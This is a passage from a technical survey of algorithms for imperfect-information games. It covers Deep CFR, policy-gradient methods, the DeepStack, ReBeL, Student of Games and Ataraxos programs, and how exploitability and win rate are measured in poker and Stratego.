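Designing an abstraction takes expert knowledge, and there is a circular problem: to know which hands can safely share a bucket, the designer needs to know how to play them well. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, replaced the buckets and tables with neural networks that learn for themselves which situations are similar. Deep CFR updates one player at a time:

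1. The program makes a fixed number of partial passes through the game, 10,000 in the main experiments. It samples everything except that player's own actions, as in Monte Carlo CFR.
2. At each of that player's decisions, it stores the regret of every action.
3. It trains a new advantage network from scratch to predict these stored regrets from the player's cards, the public cards and the bets.
4. It applies regret matching to the network's outputs to get the player's next policy.

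Deep CFR's advantage network predicts average regret, whereas CFR uses the total. This doesn't change the policy because regret matching depends only on the proportions between regrets, which stay the same when every total at a decision is divided by the same number. Deep CFR also stores the policies used during training. At the end of the run, a second network learns their average, since CFR's guarantee applies to the average policy.

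Each memory held up to 40 million entries. Once a memory was full, the program used reservoir sampling, which replaces entries at random so that the memory remains a fair sample of all iterations. When Brown and colleagues kept only the most recent entries instead, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full. Continuing to train the same advantage network, rather than retraining it from scratch each time, made the final exploitability about 50% higher.

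The first test was flop hold'em, a limit game that ends after two betting rounds and has over a billion information sets. With a network of only 98,948 parameters, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 mbb per hand, summed over both players, about the same as an abstraction with 3.6 million buckets. The best earlier neural method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), reached 47. In NFSP, each player learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past play.

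In full limit hold'em, Deep CFR beat NFSP by 43 mbb per hand. Against three table-based programs, it won by 6 mbb per hand against an abstraction with 3.3 million buckets, but lost by 6 against one with 33 million and by 11 against one with 330 million. The margin of error was 2 in each case. Deep CFR was therefore competitive with tables that required expert knowledge to design, though even the largest of these was tiny compared with the tables used to nearly solve the same game. Brown and colleagues did not test Deep CFR on no-limit hold'em.

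More iterations cannot remove all of the error, because the bound on average regret includes a term that grows with the square root of the network's prediction error and does not shrink over time. If exploitability levels off, a larger network or longer training in each iteration may help. In flop hold'em, more passes per iteration sped up convergence but did not change the final exploitability. The error from the second network can be avoided by keeping the advantage networks from earlier iterations and picking one at random for each game, which amounts to playing the average policy. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, dropped the second network in this way and reported lower exploitability than Deep CFR in poker.

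### Did poker need regret minimization?

Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that every competitive hold'em program of at least the previous six years had used some form of CFR. Many researchers concluded that ordinary reinforcement learning would not work in games with hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues challenged that view in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025). A policy-gradient method adjusts a network directly, making actions more probable when they turn out better than expected. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that these methods had done badly because researchers had tuned them poorly.

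They started from magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy-gradient method that had rivalled CFR in small games. At each decision, MMD chooses the new policy π that maximizes

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

where q(A) is the value of action A, π_t is the current policy, ρ is a reference policy, and KL measures how far apart two policies are. The first term favours good actions, the second keeps the policy close to ρ, and the third limits the size of each step. If ρ gives every action the same probability, the second term rewards randomness.

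MMD's behavior depends heavily on the size of α. Suppose one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other and these values stay fixed. MMD ends up choosing the better action 73% of the time when α = 0.1 and 99.995% of the time when α = 0.01. In a game like Rock-Paper-Scissors, a policy that reacts so sharply to small differences is likely to cycle. Popular software libraries set the corresponding number for PPO, the most widely used policy-gradient method, between 0 and 0.01, whereas Rudolph and colleagues got their best average results with values between 0.05 and 0.2.

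They compared MMD, PPO and a relative of PPO called PPG with four other methods:

- NFSP;
- PSRO, which builds up a collection of best responses;
- ESCHER, a neural form of CFR;
- R-NaD, which DeepMind used for the board game Stratego.

The five test games were Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about the dice they have rolled, and two versions each of Tic-Tac-Toe and 3×3 Hex with hidden moves. Each has between 6 and 27 million information sets. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method in each game, then reran the best five with new random seeds, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

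The policy-gradient methods did best and performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD matched them only occasionally, PSRO did poorly in most games, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. In the table below, an exploitability of 1 means a best-responding opponent wins every game. The MMD figures are approximate and come from a separate check of the software. The PSRO figures are for the setting at the cutoff for the top 10%.

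| Game | MMD | PSRO | Discounted CFR with full tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | about 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | about 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.001 |

Table-based CFR was more than a hundred times less exploitable than MMD, but it went through the whole game 512 times. By contrast, ten million steps amount to fewer than two visits per information set in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and about one visit for every three information sets in Abrupt Dark Hex. The finding therefore applies to neural methods that learn from sampled games. It is no reason to abandon CFR where the tables fit in memory, and the experiments did not test the combination of blueprint and subgame solving that Libratus and Pluribus used.

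Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not proved their hypothesis. They tested only one method from each rival family, four of the five games resemble one another, and longer training might change the ranking. They did not test Deep CFR.

Later work mostly supports policy gradients, with reservations about the choice of games. *Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026) compares several methods on a takeover auction with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007, lower than tabular CFR reached within the computing budget used. PPO averaged 0.031, with run-to-run variation almost as large as that average. A simpler policy-gradient method stalled near 0.37, so performance depends on which policy-gradient method is used.

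*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a variant that is over 15% less exploitable than PPO, PPG and MMD on three of Rudolph and colleagues' games. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that in self-play their method produces at least one policy close to a slightly modified equilibrium.

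The main objection concerns exploration. According to *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), the games in the 2025 comparison require little of it, whereas in longer games a learner may rarely reach a reward. MMD also improved only slightly in the card game Goofspiel, where *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that its measured exploitability fell from 0.79 at the first checkpoint to 0.68 at the last. Those figures came from trained opponents, so a perfect opponent could have won at least as much.

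Evidence from hold'em itself is weaker. *NashPG* (2025) includes two-player hold'em among its test games and compares final policies over 1,024 games. If the standard deviation were 5 big blinds per hand, as in limit hold'em, a match of that length would have a standard error of about 156 mbb per hand, more than Libratus's winning margin.

Self-play policy gradients have nevertheless produced strong programs in other games with hidden information. The program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked first for two months on the public two-player leaderboard of an online war game where players see only part of the map. Its training used no human games, shaped rewards or population of opponents.

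Dewey and colleagues trained a program, Solly, to play a reduced form of Liar's Poker, in which players bid on how often a digit appears across everyone's hidden numbers. Several players usually stay in the bidding, unlike in hold'em. Solly learned by self-play with a policy network and a value network, without CFR, and won more than half its hands against elite human players in both two-player and multiplayer games. Multiplayer bluffing therefore does not always require regret minimization, but these results don't show how well the method would scale to the full game.

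## Value functions over public beliefs: DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games

Libratus and Pluribus search during play, but neither has a learned value function. A poker position has a single value for a network to learn only if its description includes the probability of each hand the players might hold. DeepStack (2017), ReBeL (2020) and Student of Games (2021) all use this idea.

### The referee game

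Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, a referee sees the cards but the players do not. On each turn, the player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each of the 52 cards, which takes 156 numbers. The referee then picks an action at random using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds.

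Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can work out the new probability of each card. Suppose a player announces that they would always raise with an ace and would raise a quarter of the time with any other card, and the referee then raises. Weighting each card by its probability of a raise gives the four aces a total weight of 4 and the other 48 cards a total of 12. The probability that the player holds an ace rises from 4/52, about 8%, to 4/16, or 25%.

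The state of this game, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, consists of the public events so far and 104 probabilities, one per card for each player. If the players of the original game know each other's policies, they learn nothing new from the announcements, so the two games are strategically identical. Game theorists commonly assume that players know each other's policies, partly because an opponent who plays for long enough could work out the policy.

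The referee's version has no hidden information, so in a two-player zero-sum game every public belief state has a unique value, as a chess position does. Looking one move ahead now works even in the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, because the state after "always Rock" is worth −1 and the state after the 40/40/20 mix is worth zero.

A move is now a list of 156 probabilities, so a program cannot try the possible moves one by one as AlphaZero does. It can instead improve the list gradually with an algorithm such as CFR, because finding the best list in these games is a convex optimization problem, in which small improvements do not get stuck short of the best answer.

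### Why the network returns a value for every hand

CFR updates the policy separately for each private hand, so it needs a value for each hand. A coin game from one of Brown and colleagues' proofs shows why a single number is not enough. A coin lies heads up with probability β. Player 1 sees it and player 2 guesses, winning a point from player 1 if right and losing a point if wrong.

If player 2 guesses heads, player 1 scores 1 − 2β on average, and if player 2 guesses tails, player 1 scores 2β − 1. Player 2 chooses the guess that gives player 1 the lower score, so the state is worth −|1 − 2β| to player 1, which is −0.8 at β = 0.9.

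Now suppose that player 1's earlier choices determine how often the game reaches this point with heads and how often with tails. Player 1 can use the separate values, but not the single figure of −0.8, to decide which of those choices to change. Player 2 will guess heads, so player 1 scores −1 with heads and +1 with tails, and should try to arrive with tails more often.

The separate values also follow from the slope of the overall value, which is −2 at β = 0.9. Following that slope from 0.9 to certain heads changes the overall value of −0.8 by 0.1 × (−2), giving −1. Following it to certain tails changes the value by −0.9 × (−2), giving +1. Brown and colleagues proved that this relationship holds in every two-player zero-sum game. A network with a single output would therefore be enough in theory, but they trained theirs to return the separate values directly.

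Hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands. ReBeL's value network takes 1,326 probabilities for each player, along with eight numbers for the public cards, the pot and whose turn it is, and returns 1,326 values for one player. These values are not always unique. In the coin game at β = 0.5, player 2 can guess heads with any probability, and each choice gives player 1 different values for heads and tails, although their average is always zero. A network can therefore appear to make errors when it has learned the values of a different equilibrium.

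### DeepStack: solving the game again at every decision

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) described the first sound method of searching to a limited depth with a learned value function in a game with hidden information. The program plays two-player no-limit hold'em without a blueprint. It keeps track of the probability of each hand it could hold and an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each possible hand.

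Whenever it has to act, DeepStack runs CFR on the part of the game just ahead. The opponent can enter that part or take the stored payoff for their hand, as in safe subgame solving. DeepStack then draws an action from the resulting policy, throws the policy away and keeps only the two lists, which it updates as follows:

- After its own action, it recalculates the probabilities of its own hands and takes the opponent's payoffs from the solution it has just computed.
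- After a new public card, it removes the hands that the card rules out and takes the payoffs that the solution gave for that card.
- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Because of the last rule, DeepStack starts the next calculation from the actual pot and never has to round an unfamiliar bet to a familiar size.

Solving to the end of the hand would take far too long except in the last rounds. Searching only four actions ahead reduces the problem from 10^160 decision points to at most 10^17. Allowing only folds, calls, two or three bet sizes and all-in bets reduces it to about 10^7, which one consumer graphics card could solve in under five seconds. A neural network supplies the value of every hand at the points where the search stops. DeepStack has to run this network again in every iteration of CFR, because the probabilities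 of the hands change whenever the policy changes, whereas a chess program needs to evaluate such a position only once.

If the network's error is below ε and CFR runs for T iterations, DeepStack's exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. More computing time thus reduces only the second term. The theorem doesn't cover the program that actually played, because leaving out most bet sizes breaks one of its assumptions.

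Moravčík and colleagues trained the networks backwards from the end of the game. They generated 10 million random situations in the third betting round, solved each one to the end of the hand, and trained a network on the results. They then generated a million situations in the second round and solved those using the first network's values at the depth limit.

The situations were random, but the procedure for generating them used poker knowledge. Pot sizes roughly followed those in games between older programs. To assign probabilities to hands, the procedure sorted the hands by strength and split them into a stronger and a weaker half. It then divided the total probability between the halves at random and repeated these steps within each half. The networks also received the hands in 1,000 groups of similar strength rather than individually.

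The third-round network had an average loss, relative to the pot, of 0.016 on its training data and 0.026 on situations held back from training. The second-round network, which had a tenth as many examples, had losses of 0.008 and 0.034. A gap that wide usually means that the network has partly memorised its examples and needs more of them.

In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played a total of 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won 492 mbb per hand. After a statistical correction for luck, the figure was 486, with a 95% margin of error of 40. Only 11 players completed the 3,000 hands each was supposed to play, and DeepStack's win was statistically significant against ten of them. The exception, Martin Sturc, did best, losing an estimated 70 mbb per hand with a margin of error of 119.

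These figures don't show that DeepStack was stronger than Libratus, which beat its four specialists by 147 mbb per hand. DeepStack's opponents only had to describe themselves as professional poker players. The best five finishers lost between 70 and 207 mbb per hand, while the worst two lost about 1,000, more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. Only the top three received prizes, so players who had fallen far behind had little financial reason to play carefully.

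### ReBeL: learning the values through self-play

DeepStack learned from situations that its builders generated, not from games it had played. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random: most of the resulting positions would never occur in a real game. Their program, ReBeL (short for Recursive Belief-based Learning), finds its own training situations. A training game works like this:

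1. ReBeL starts from the current public belief state and builds the part of the game just ahead, which in hold'em runs to the end of the betting round.
2. It runs CFR on that part. The value network supplies the values at the end, given the probabilities that the current policy implies.
3. It stores the average value of every hand at the starting state as a training example for the value network. It can also store the policies to train a policy network, which gives later searches a better starting point.
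4. It picks one of the CFR iterations at random and follows that iteration's policy to the end of the part it has just solved. One of the players sometimes acts at random, so that training also covers unusual situations.
5. It repeats the process from the state it has reached until the game is over.

The network can first learn correct values near the end of a hand, where the rules determine the score. Searches in earlier rounds then use these values, so accurate estimates spread backwards through the game. ReBeL picks a random iteration in step 4 because CFR uses the network's values throughout its run. If the network were trained only on beliefs from the finished solution, it would be unreliable for the beliefs that arise in earlier iterations.

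#### Safe search by choosing an iteration at random

Against a real opponent, ReBeL cannot compute the true public belief state because the opponent's policy is unknown. If the search treats its estimate as correct, it may choose a single reply that the opponent can beat every time, as can happen in unsafe subgame solving.

Brown and colleagues say that earlier safe methods add constraints that weaken play in practice, and that no competitive program had relied entirely on these methods. Even DeepStack partly assumed that its estimate of the opponent's hands was right when it acted first in a betting round, and so gave up its safety guarantee there.

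ReBeL has no such constraints. During play, as in training, it picks a random CFR iteration, assumes both players have followed that iteration's policy, and searches from the resulting beliefs. In the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors game, if player 1 leans towards Rock in the chosen iteration, ReBeL replies with Paper, and if player 1 leans towards Paper, ReBeL replies with Scissors. Each reply alone may be easy to beat, but choosing the iteration at random mixes them in approximately the equilibrium proportions. This works only if the opponent cannot find out which iteration ReBeL has picked. Early iterations may also have very poor policies, so ReBeL uses Linear CFR, which gives them little weight.

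Two theorems support the method. The first assumes a value function that perfectly stores the latest result for every state. With T iterations per search, repeated self-play reduces its error to at most C/√T for every state that can come up in play, where C depends on the game. The second theorem bounds how far play with a network trained in this way can be from equilibrium. The bound is the sum of a term proportional to the network's error and a term that shrinks as T grows. Neither theorem guarantees that a real network will learn accurate values, and both apply only to two-player zero-sum games.

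The hold'em program also used a shortcut that nobody had proved sound. In standard depth-limited CFR, the network's input is the beliefs that follow from the current iteration's policy, which can vary widely between iterations. Brown and colleagues instead used the average policy, which changes slowly, and approximated the values CFR needed from the difference between successive outputs. With otherwise identical training, the program lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 10 ± 3 mbb per hand using the proven method and beat it by 9 ± 4 using the shortcut.

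#### What self-play added

Brown and colleagues tested the training method on a shortened form of no-limit hold'em in which both players automatically check or call in the first two betting rounds. This game still has about 2 × 10^11 information sets, but they could measure exploitability in part of it. ReBeL was about as hard to exploit as a policy from 125 iterations of CFR on the full game. Leading poker programs have typically used between 100 and 1,000 iterations. A value network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

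DeepStack trained successfully on random situations, so randomness alone does not explain why ReBeL's random-beliefs test failed. DeepStack made its random situations more realistic and grouped similar hands, and ReBeL's test did neither. In a new game, researchers may not know which situations are realistic or which hands are similar, and self-play reduces the need for that knowledge. ReBeL still used some poker knowledge, since its developers chose the small set of bet sizes it considered in training.

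In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had lost the least of Libratus's four opponents. ReBeL won by 165 mbb per hand after a correction for luck, with an uncertainty of 69. Brown and colleagues call the 69 both a standard deviation and a standard error. It has to be the standard error of the average, because single hands vary far more than that, since folding the big blind loses 1,000 mbb. The 95% interval runs from about 30 to 300 mbb per hand. ReBeL very probably played better than Kim, but 7,500 hands against one opponent are too few to measure the margin precisely.

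ReBeL also came close to equilibrium in Liar's Dice, although running CFR on the whole game came closer where that was possible. With one six-sided die per player, ReBeL's exploitability was at most 0.024, compared with 0.002 for full CFR with the same number of iterations. A learned value function is useful mainly in games too large to solve in full.

### Student of Games: one algorithm for four games

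ReBeL searches to a fixed depth, which suits poker because every betting round has a natural end. Chess and Go programs do better when they search further along promising lines. In *Student of Games*, Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) combined this selective search with public belief states. Several of them had also worked on DeepStack.

Student of Games searches with growing-tree CFR, which starts with a tree of the current state and the states one step ahead, then alternates between two phases. In the first, it runs CFR on the current tree, using a network to estimate the values at the tree's edge. In the second, it samples both players' private information from the current beliefs, plays forward until it reaches a public state outside the tree, and adds that state. While playing forward, it chooses actions using an equal mix of CFR's average policy and a rule like AlphaZero's.

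In chess and Go, the search adds one new move at a time, since a single good move is enough. In games with hidden information, it adds all the available actions at once, because the best policy may need to mix several of them.

The network trains on the results of self-play games and on belief states from the searches. During a search, the program queries the network about belief states at the edge of the tree. It saves some of these queries, solves them later with separate searches and trains the network on the answers. Those searches produce further queries, and the program saves between 10% and 20% of these as well. The network therefore also learns about situations that the search considers but the players never reach.

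Student of Games protects itself during play with DeepStack's re-solving method rather than ReBeL's random iterations. This allows it to train with small searches and play with much larger ones, as AlphaZero does, while ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search algorithm in both. Schmid and colleagues proved that after one initial search and D later ones, exploitability is at most

(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T))

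where ε is the value network's error, F and N measure the size of the search tree, U is the range of possible values, A is the largest number of actions and T is the number of iterations. The first factor is 17 for a hand with three later searches and 202 for a game with 40. A long game therefore needs a much more accurate network, or much more search, to get the same guarantee.

Schmid and colleagues tested the algorithm on chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and the board game Scotland Yard. In Scotland Yard, detectives pursue a fugitive through London. They see what kind of transport the fugitive uses but see the fugitive's location only in certain rounds.

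In chess, Student of Games beat the 2016 version of Stockfish when Stockfish had four processor threads and one second per move, but it was weaker than AlphaZero. The gap was much wider in Go, where it won only two of 400 games against an AlphaZero trained with similar computing resources, a difference of about 920 Elo rating points. Schmid and colleagues nevertheless estimate that Student of Games plays Go as well as a top human amateur, and possibly a professional.

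They suspect that this weakness comes from the algorithm's generality. AlphaZero follows one path through its tree in each simulation, while CFR revisits the whole tree every time it updates the policy. The tree also grows during the search, so ten times as many iterations take roughly a hundred times as long. The extra work is necessary when a player must hide information but is largely wasted in Go, where nothing is hidden.

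In hold'em, Student of Games beat the program Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb per hand. ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45, although the two may have played different versions of it. In Scotland Yard, Student of Games won 55% of its games against PimBot, the strongest existing program, even though it ran 400 simulations per search and PimBot ran 10 million. Schmid and colleagues did not test Student of Games against strong human players in any of the four games, so the results show that one method can play all four well, but not that it is superhuman.

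### When there are too many hidden possibilities

DeepStack, ReBeL and Student of Games all need a complete list of the private information each player might have. In Hold'em, the list has 1,326 entries. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag, there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and no network can take in a probability for each. Whether a public belief state is practical in a new setting therefore depends first on the number of these possibilities.

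DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash avoided the problem by playing directly from a policy learned through self-play, without search. In 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon. Schmid and colleagues call its performance human-level. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a rival program, think the Gravon result overstates its strength. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), they point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then and that the opponents did not know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

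The rival program, Ataraxos, does search. One network proposes moves and predicts the result, and another learns from self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. The second network fills in one piece at a time, so the program can sample as many plausible arrangements as it has time for without listing them all. Schmid and colleagues had suggested this kind of sampling as a way around the limits of Student of Games.

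Before each move, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements and plays out each candidate move from them, using its own policy for both sides. Against its main human opponent, it ran 1,000 of these continuations, each up to 40 moves deep, in about 1.26 seconds. It averages the predicted results to estimate each move's value, then updates its policy for the current decision once, using magnetic mirror descent, the policy-gradient method from the previous section.

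The update limits how far the new policy can move from the trained one. If the trained policy and the reference policy both consider two moves equally likely, and the search rates one higher by d, the odds in its favour become

e^(d / (α + λ))

where α = 0.002 is the strength of the pull towards the reference policy and λ = 0.02 is the strength of the pull towards the trained policy. If d = 0.02, Ataraxos picks the better-looking move about 71% of the time. Without λ it would do so 99.995% of the time, even though a difference that small might be an error in the estimates.

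Sokota and colleagues measured how much each part of the search contributes to playing strength:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Trained policy without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without learned beliefs about hidden pieces | 2148 |
| Search without the pull towards the trained policy | 1733 |

Search added 123 points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 67% against the version without it. When search was not pulled towards the trained policy, the program was far weaker with search than without it. Sokota and colleagues explain that the program then exploits quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share. A program that plays worse when it searches more may have the same problem.

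Ataraxos lacks the equilibrium guarantees of the earlier programs. Its beliefs about hidden pieces are based on the assumption that the opponent plays as Ataraxos would, and this kind of assumption can make search unsafe. The evidence for its strength comes from its games. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could safely repeat any trick that worked. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

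Matches of Barrage, a smaller form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, suggest that search also helps against people. Ataraxos without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. With search it won by 31 to 14, with five draws, although he had already played 50 games against a very similar opponent.

Most of Ataraxos's strength still comes from self-play. Early in training, it takes large steps and gets a strong reward for varied play, and both shrink over time. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the reward too quickly, the program improved rapidly at first, then became predictable, learned little more and was often easy to exploit. Training cost less than \$8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost between \$3 million and \$4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash developer's memory.

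In some games, a policy trained by self-play may be enough. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that a policy trained for seven days on four graphics processors beat the game's two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. Martin Schmid and Viliam Lisý, two of the three people who wrote the paper, had helped to build DeepStack.

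Sokota and colleagues expect only limited gains from letting Ataraxos search for longer, because its search imitates a single training step. One remedy they suggest comes from Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm's 2025 work on fog-of-war chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Each player may know a lot about the position, but they share very little of that knowledge, so a public belief state would have to cover a vast number of positions. Zhang and Sandholm's search does not depend on common knowledge, and they describe the program that uses it as superhuman.

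## Testing the result: exploitability versus win rate

Bowling and colleagues could calculate Cepheus's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent would win from it. Nobody can do this for a program that plays full no-limit hold'em, so the evidence for Libratus, DeepStack and ReBeL comes mainly from matches. Matches measure win rate, which is the average result against particular opponents.

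Exploitability and win rate can rank strategies in opposite orders. An example is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, with one point for a win, against an opponent who chooses Scissors 60% of the time and Rock and Paper 20% each.

| Policy | Score against this opponent | Score against a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Rock | +0.4 | −1 | 1 |
| Equal mix of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
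| The opponent's own policy | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

"Always Rock" is the best response to this opponent, but it loses every game to a player who always chooses Paper, so it is more exploitable than the policy it beats. The equal mix, which nobody can exploit, only breaks even against both.

With u(x, y) again standing for the first player's expected score, a program that plays x from the first seat and y from the second has an exploitability of

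½ [max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)]

The first term is the most that any opponent can score when the program plays in the second seat. The second is the least that the program can score in the first seat. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that the equilibrium score cancels out of this sum, so measuring exploitability doesn't require solving the game. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the ½ but calls the result exploitability too. Two papers can therefore give figures for the same policy that differ by a factor of two.

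Exploitability doesn't measure how hard a program's weakness is to find. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the weakness. Win rate may be more useful for a program that meets each opponent once. Exploitability matters more when opponents can study the program or copy one another's strategies.

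### Exact values and lower bounds

| Test | Typical cost | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | 30 microseconds in Leduc hold'em, impossible in no-limit hold'em | Exact value |
| Local best response | Up to 8 hours per 1,000 hands of no-limit hold'em | Lower bound |
| Trained best response | A day on 68 specialised chips for chess or Go | Lower bound |
| Open challenge to the public | Four days and 7,257 games for OpenAI Five | Lower bound, if the same opponents keep winning |
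| Ladder rating | Enough games for a stable rating | An average, with no useful bound |

A program computes an exact best response by holding the policy fixed, which turns the game into a one-player problem, and finding the best reply at every information set. This requires going through the whole game. Rudolph and colleagues did this for their test games, and it is barely feasible in limit hold'em, but no-limit hold'em is far too large.

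The other tests all match the policy against particular opponents. If an opponent wins an average of m points while playing both seats equally often, the policy's exploitability is at least m, because a best response would do at least as well. These tests don't set an upper bound, so a policy that beats every opponent tested may still be highly exploitable.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response (LBR), a test that takes little computation. LBR needs access to the probability that the tested program would take each action with each possible hand. It uses these probabilities to track how likely the program is to hold each of the 1,326 hands. At every decision, LBR picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again.

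Suppose the pot is P, LBR has nothing to call, and it is considering a bet of a. If the program folds with probability f, and LBR beats the hands that don't fold with probability q, the bet is worth

f × P + (1 − f) × [q × (P + a) − (1 − q) × a]

With a pot of four big blinds and a 40% chance of winning, checking is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 big blinds to local best response (LBR). If LBR instead bets four big blinds, its chance of winning when called is 25% in this example. If the program folds 60% of the time, the bet is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4) = 2.0, so LBR bluffs. If the program folds only half the time, the bet is worth 1.5, so LBR checks. LBR can therefore profit from excessive folding without working out a complete counter-strategy.

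LBR's short-sightedness can make its lower bound on exploitability much too low. Against a program that always calls, a best response waits for the last card and then goes all-in with the better half of its hands, which wins about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as it is the favourite and wins only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made LBR check or call in the first two betting rounds, it won 49. Against the competition program Slumbot, LBR won 763 mbb per hand when it could bet from the start and 3,763 when it had to wait. It is therefore sensible to run LBR with several settings and report the highest result.

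In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the winning margin in each match between the top three programs was less than 24 mbb per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-place programs (Slumbot and Act1) and two older ones. All four were exploitable for at least 3,180 mbb per hand, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The table below combines their figures with those that Moravčík and colleagues later published for DeepStack. Positive numbers are LBR's winnings in mbb per hand.

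| Program | LBR may only fold or call | LBR's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 3,302 |
| Program with no card abstraction | −424 | 2,403 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 |

Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the competition, although LBR won more from Slumbot than from Act1. Neither bot faced an opponent in the competition that searched for its weaknesses.

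*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) attributes such losses to the way these programs round unfamiliar bets to familiar ones. Lisý and Bowling's results point more towards card abstraction. LBR won its 4,020 from Slumbot using only folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. Such programs almost always include these actions in their abstractions, so they don't need to round them. Allowing LBR dozens of other bet sizes did not increase its winnings.

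Rounding is clearly the problem for the program with no card abstraction, whose strategy covers only those four actions. LBR lost 536 mbb per hand to it when limited to the same four, but won 2,403 when it could bet other amounts. LBR's loss doesn't mean the program is unexploitable within the four actions, since a full best response limited to them wins 90 mbb per hand.

The same caution applies to DeepStack. LBR lost at least 383 mbb per hand to it in every setting, so DeepStack does not have the glaring weaknesses of the older programs. But exploitability can never be negative, so this result doesn't measure how much a better opponent could win. Moravčík and colleagues leave open whether DeepStack is hard to exploit or LBR is too simple to exploit it.

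### DeepStack, Slumbot and Supremus

Zarick and colleagues, most of them at the company Minimal AI, rebuilt DeepStack and played it against a later version of Slumbot for 150,000 hands. They then played their own program, Supremus, against Slumbot for the same number of hands. Supremus combines DeepStack's method with a faster form of CFR, more bet sizes and more training data. For the second betting round, for instance, its value network learned from five million solved situations, compared with DeepStack's one million, and its error on new situations was about a third of DeepStack's. The figures are in mbb per hand, with one standard error.

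| Program | Result against Slumbot | Result against LBR limited to folding and calling |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt DeepStack | −63 ± 40 | +536 ± 68 |
| Supremus | +176 ± 44 | +951 ± 96 |

The 2016 version of Slumbot lost 522 mbb per hand to the same form of LBR. The rebuilt DeepStack did over 1,000 mbb per hand better on that test, yet it seems to have lost to Slumbot in head-to-head play. That loss is uncertain because it is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The gap of 239 mbb per hand between the two programs' results against Slumbot is much more certain, with a standard error of about 60.

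It is less clear how far this result applies to the original DeepStack. The rebuilt networks were more accurate than the published ones, and the two versions folded similar hands when they acted first. But the rebuilt program handled the third betting round differently, because Moravčík and colleagues had not described their hand groupings for that round.

Zarick and colleagues also conclude that Supremus is less exploitable than DeepStack, but their evidence is thin. LBR lost to both programs, so it gives no positive lower bound on the exploitability of either. They also used LBR's weakest setting, which had won only 522 mbb per hand against the 2016 version of Slumbot, a program exploitable for at least 4,020.

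### Training an opponent to find the weakness

LBR relies on a rule of thumb specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced that rule with a learned policy and value function, and trained an AlphaZero-like program solely to beat one fixed opponent. During search, this program draws the opponent's hidden cards from their exact probabilities, so, like LBR, it needs access to the opponent's policy.

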